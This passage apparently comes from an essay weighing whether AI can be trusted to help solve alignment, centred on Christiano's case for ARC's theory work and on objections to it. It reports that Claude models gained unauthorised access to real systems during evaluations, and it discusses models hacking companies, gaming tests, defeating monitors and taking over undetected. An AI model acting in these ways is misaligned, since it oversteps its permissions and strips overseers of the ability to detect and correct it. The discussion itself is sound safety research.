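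Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026. Anthropic attributes these incidents partly to poor operational security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is especially bad in a researcher whose work nobody can check, because a system could rationalise away a gap in its own ELK argument without intending to mislead.

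### Christiano's case for doing some theory now

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 partly because he doesn't want to leave all of this work to future AI systems. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over.

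He thinks many existing methods could fail together. Attempts to influence how models generalise all assume that the details of training matter. If very capable models end up pursuing whatever training rewards, however developers set up that training, these attempts all fail. Monitoring stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out, because they can't tell a real warning from a false one. Better detection would reveal the problem but might not provide a way to fix it.

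In that case, developers could slow down and look for something new, but Christiano expects this to give them months or years, not decades. People would be busy with immediate threats. AI systems would speed up a lot of work, but their strategic decisions and conceptual research might remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. Even very competent systems might struggle to divide a hard problem so that many copies could solve it quickly. If they did find a solution in an unfamiliar area, people might not understand it soon enough to trust and use it.

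This last worry would apply to a correct solution to ELK, because a reviewer who could check it given five years might have only five months.

Christiano therefore wants people to do some of the thinking in advance. He argues that this early work is unlikely to turn out to be about the wrong kind of AI. In 2016 he wrote down his best guess at what transformative AI would look like, and he thinks it describes 2026 well. He expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. He also doubts that waiting to see how current methods fail would provide much inspiration. In his view, a model that hacks a company to get a better score and a model that tries to take over a government could differ only in how capable they are.

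He gives ARC only about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, or by a fiftieth. If all of that benefit came from the 10% of cases in which ARC succeeds, its work would have to remove about a fifth of the risk in those cases. He adds that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

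He doesn't reject AI help. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and ARC is hiring somebody to automate as much of its research as possible. But he doesn't think future AI help will make today's preparation irrelevant.

### Objections to Christiano's position

One commenter thought the estimate of 20–30% was too generous to existing methods. The commenter argued that it makes little sense to ask whether developers' methods will keep working when developers have not aligned even today's models. In the commenter's view, most so-called alignment techniques are ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and supervision is so poor that developers took weeks to notice their models hacking other companies. Christiano replied that existing systems won't take over and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

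He sees this as one of the main arguments against working at ARC. In the other 70–80% of cases, existing methods could work in principle, but developers might still apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. Someone who wants to reduce the risk could reasonably work on improving how developers apply these methods instead.

Other commenters questioned whether ARC's explanations would help even if researchers found them. One argued that whether an action is aligned depends on what somebody wanted, the circumstances and the consequences, none of which can be determined from a model's weights. Another asked why a model that games tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a model can control how it behaves in training, but a good enough explanation would also predict how it would behave elsewhere, so developers could penalise it for that predicted behaviour.

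In a third exchange, Christiano said he expects that ARC's methods would never output "the model is trying to take over". Instead, people could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. This probability would jump when a takeover attempt began, unless the model could take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. People could ask about a more thorough investigation, carried out after shutting down every AI, but Christiano considers even this far from foolproof.

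To get past this, ARC would have to define the presence of a diamond as whatever *causes* what people observe when a diamond is there. Christiano has some ideas about why this should work, but says they are far from a complete explanation.

### Which premise each author doubts

These authors disagree about different steps of the bootstrapping argument, and different evidence would change their minds.

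| Author | Doubtful premise | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | That people can recognise correct conceptual research from its content alone | Tests in which people use AI to reproduce results they couldn't judge themselves, from models that aren't scheming |
| Clymer | That anyone needs a worst-case solution | Agents that rediscover held-out research and make superhuman forecasts, with checks for misalignment |
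| Bowkis and colleagues | That people can recognise correct research, even from systems that aren't scheming | A way to evaluate the true task, or a reliable theory of how training generalises |
| Christiano | That tested methods will last long enough, and that people will understand AI solutions in time | For ARC's alternative, explanations of trained networks that predict their behaviour more efficiently than sampling |

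Clymer's position is the most radical because it would make the search for a worst-case solution unnecessary. It also depends most heavily on the premise that tested methods can keep the first very capable systems honest. If Christiano's 20–30% is about right, that premise could well hold for early systems but fail for later ones, which would need a worst-case solution.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues more than it first appears. Both want experiments on tasks with known answers, and both would learn something from a model that rediscovered five years of alignment research. Carlsmith would probably take a good result as a reason to give the model more conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues would first want to know why success on that research should carry over to problems nobody has solved. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest this is a fair question, because two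 kinds of training that looked equally good on one test had quite different effects on another.

Christiano's worry about time is harder to test in advance. Researchers could give experts an unfamiliar but correct AI-written result, along with several subtly wrong ones, and measure how long they take to identify the correct one. If experts needed months to judge results that someone had already checked, a reviewer with a new solution to ELK and a deadline would probably have to trust the system or do without the solution.
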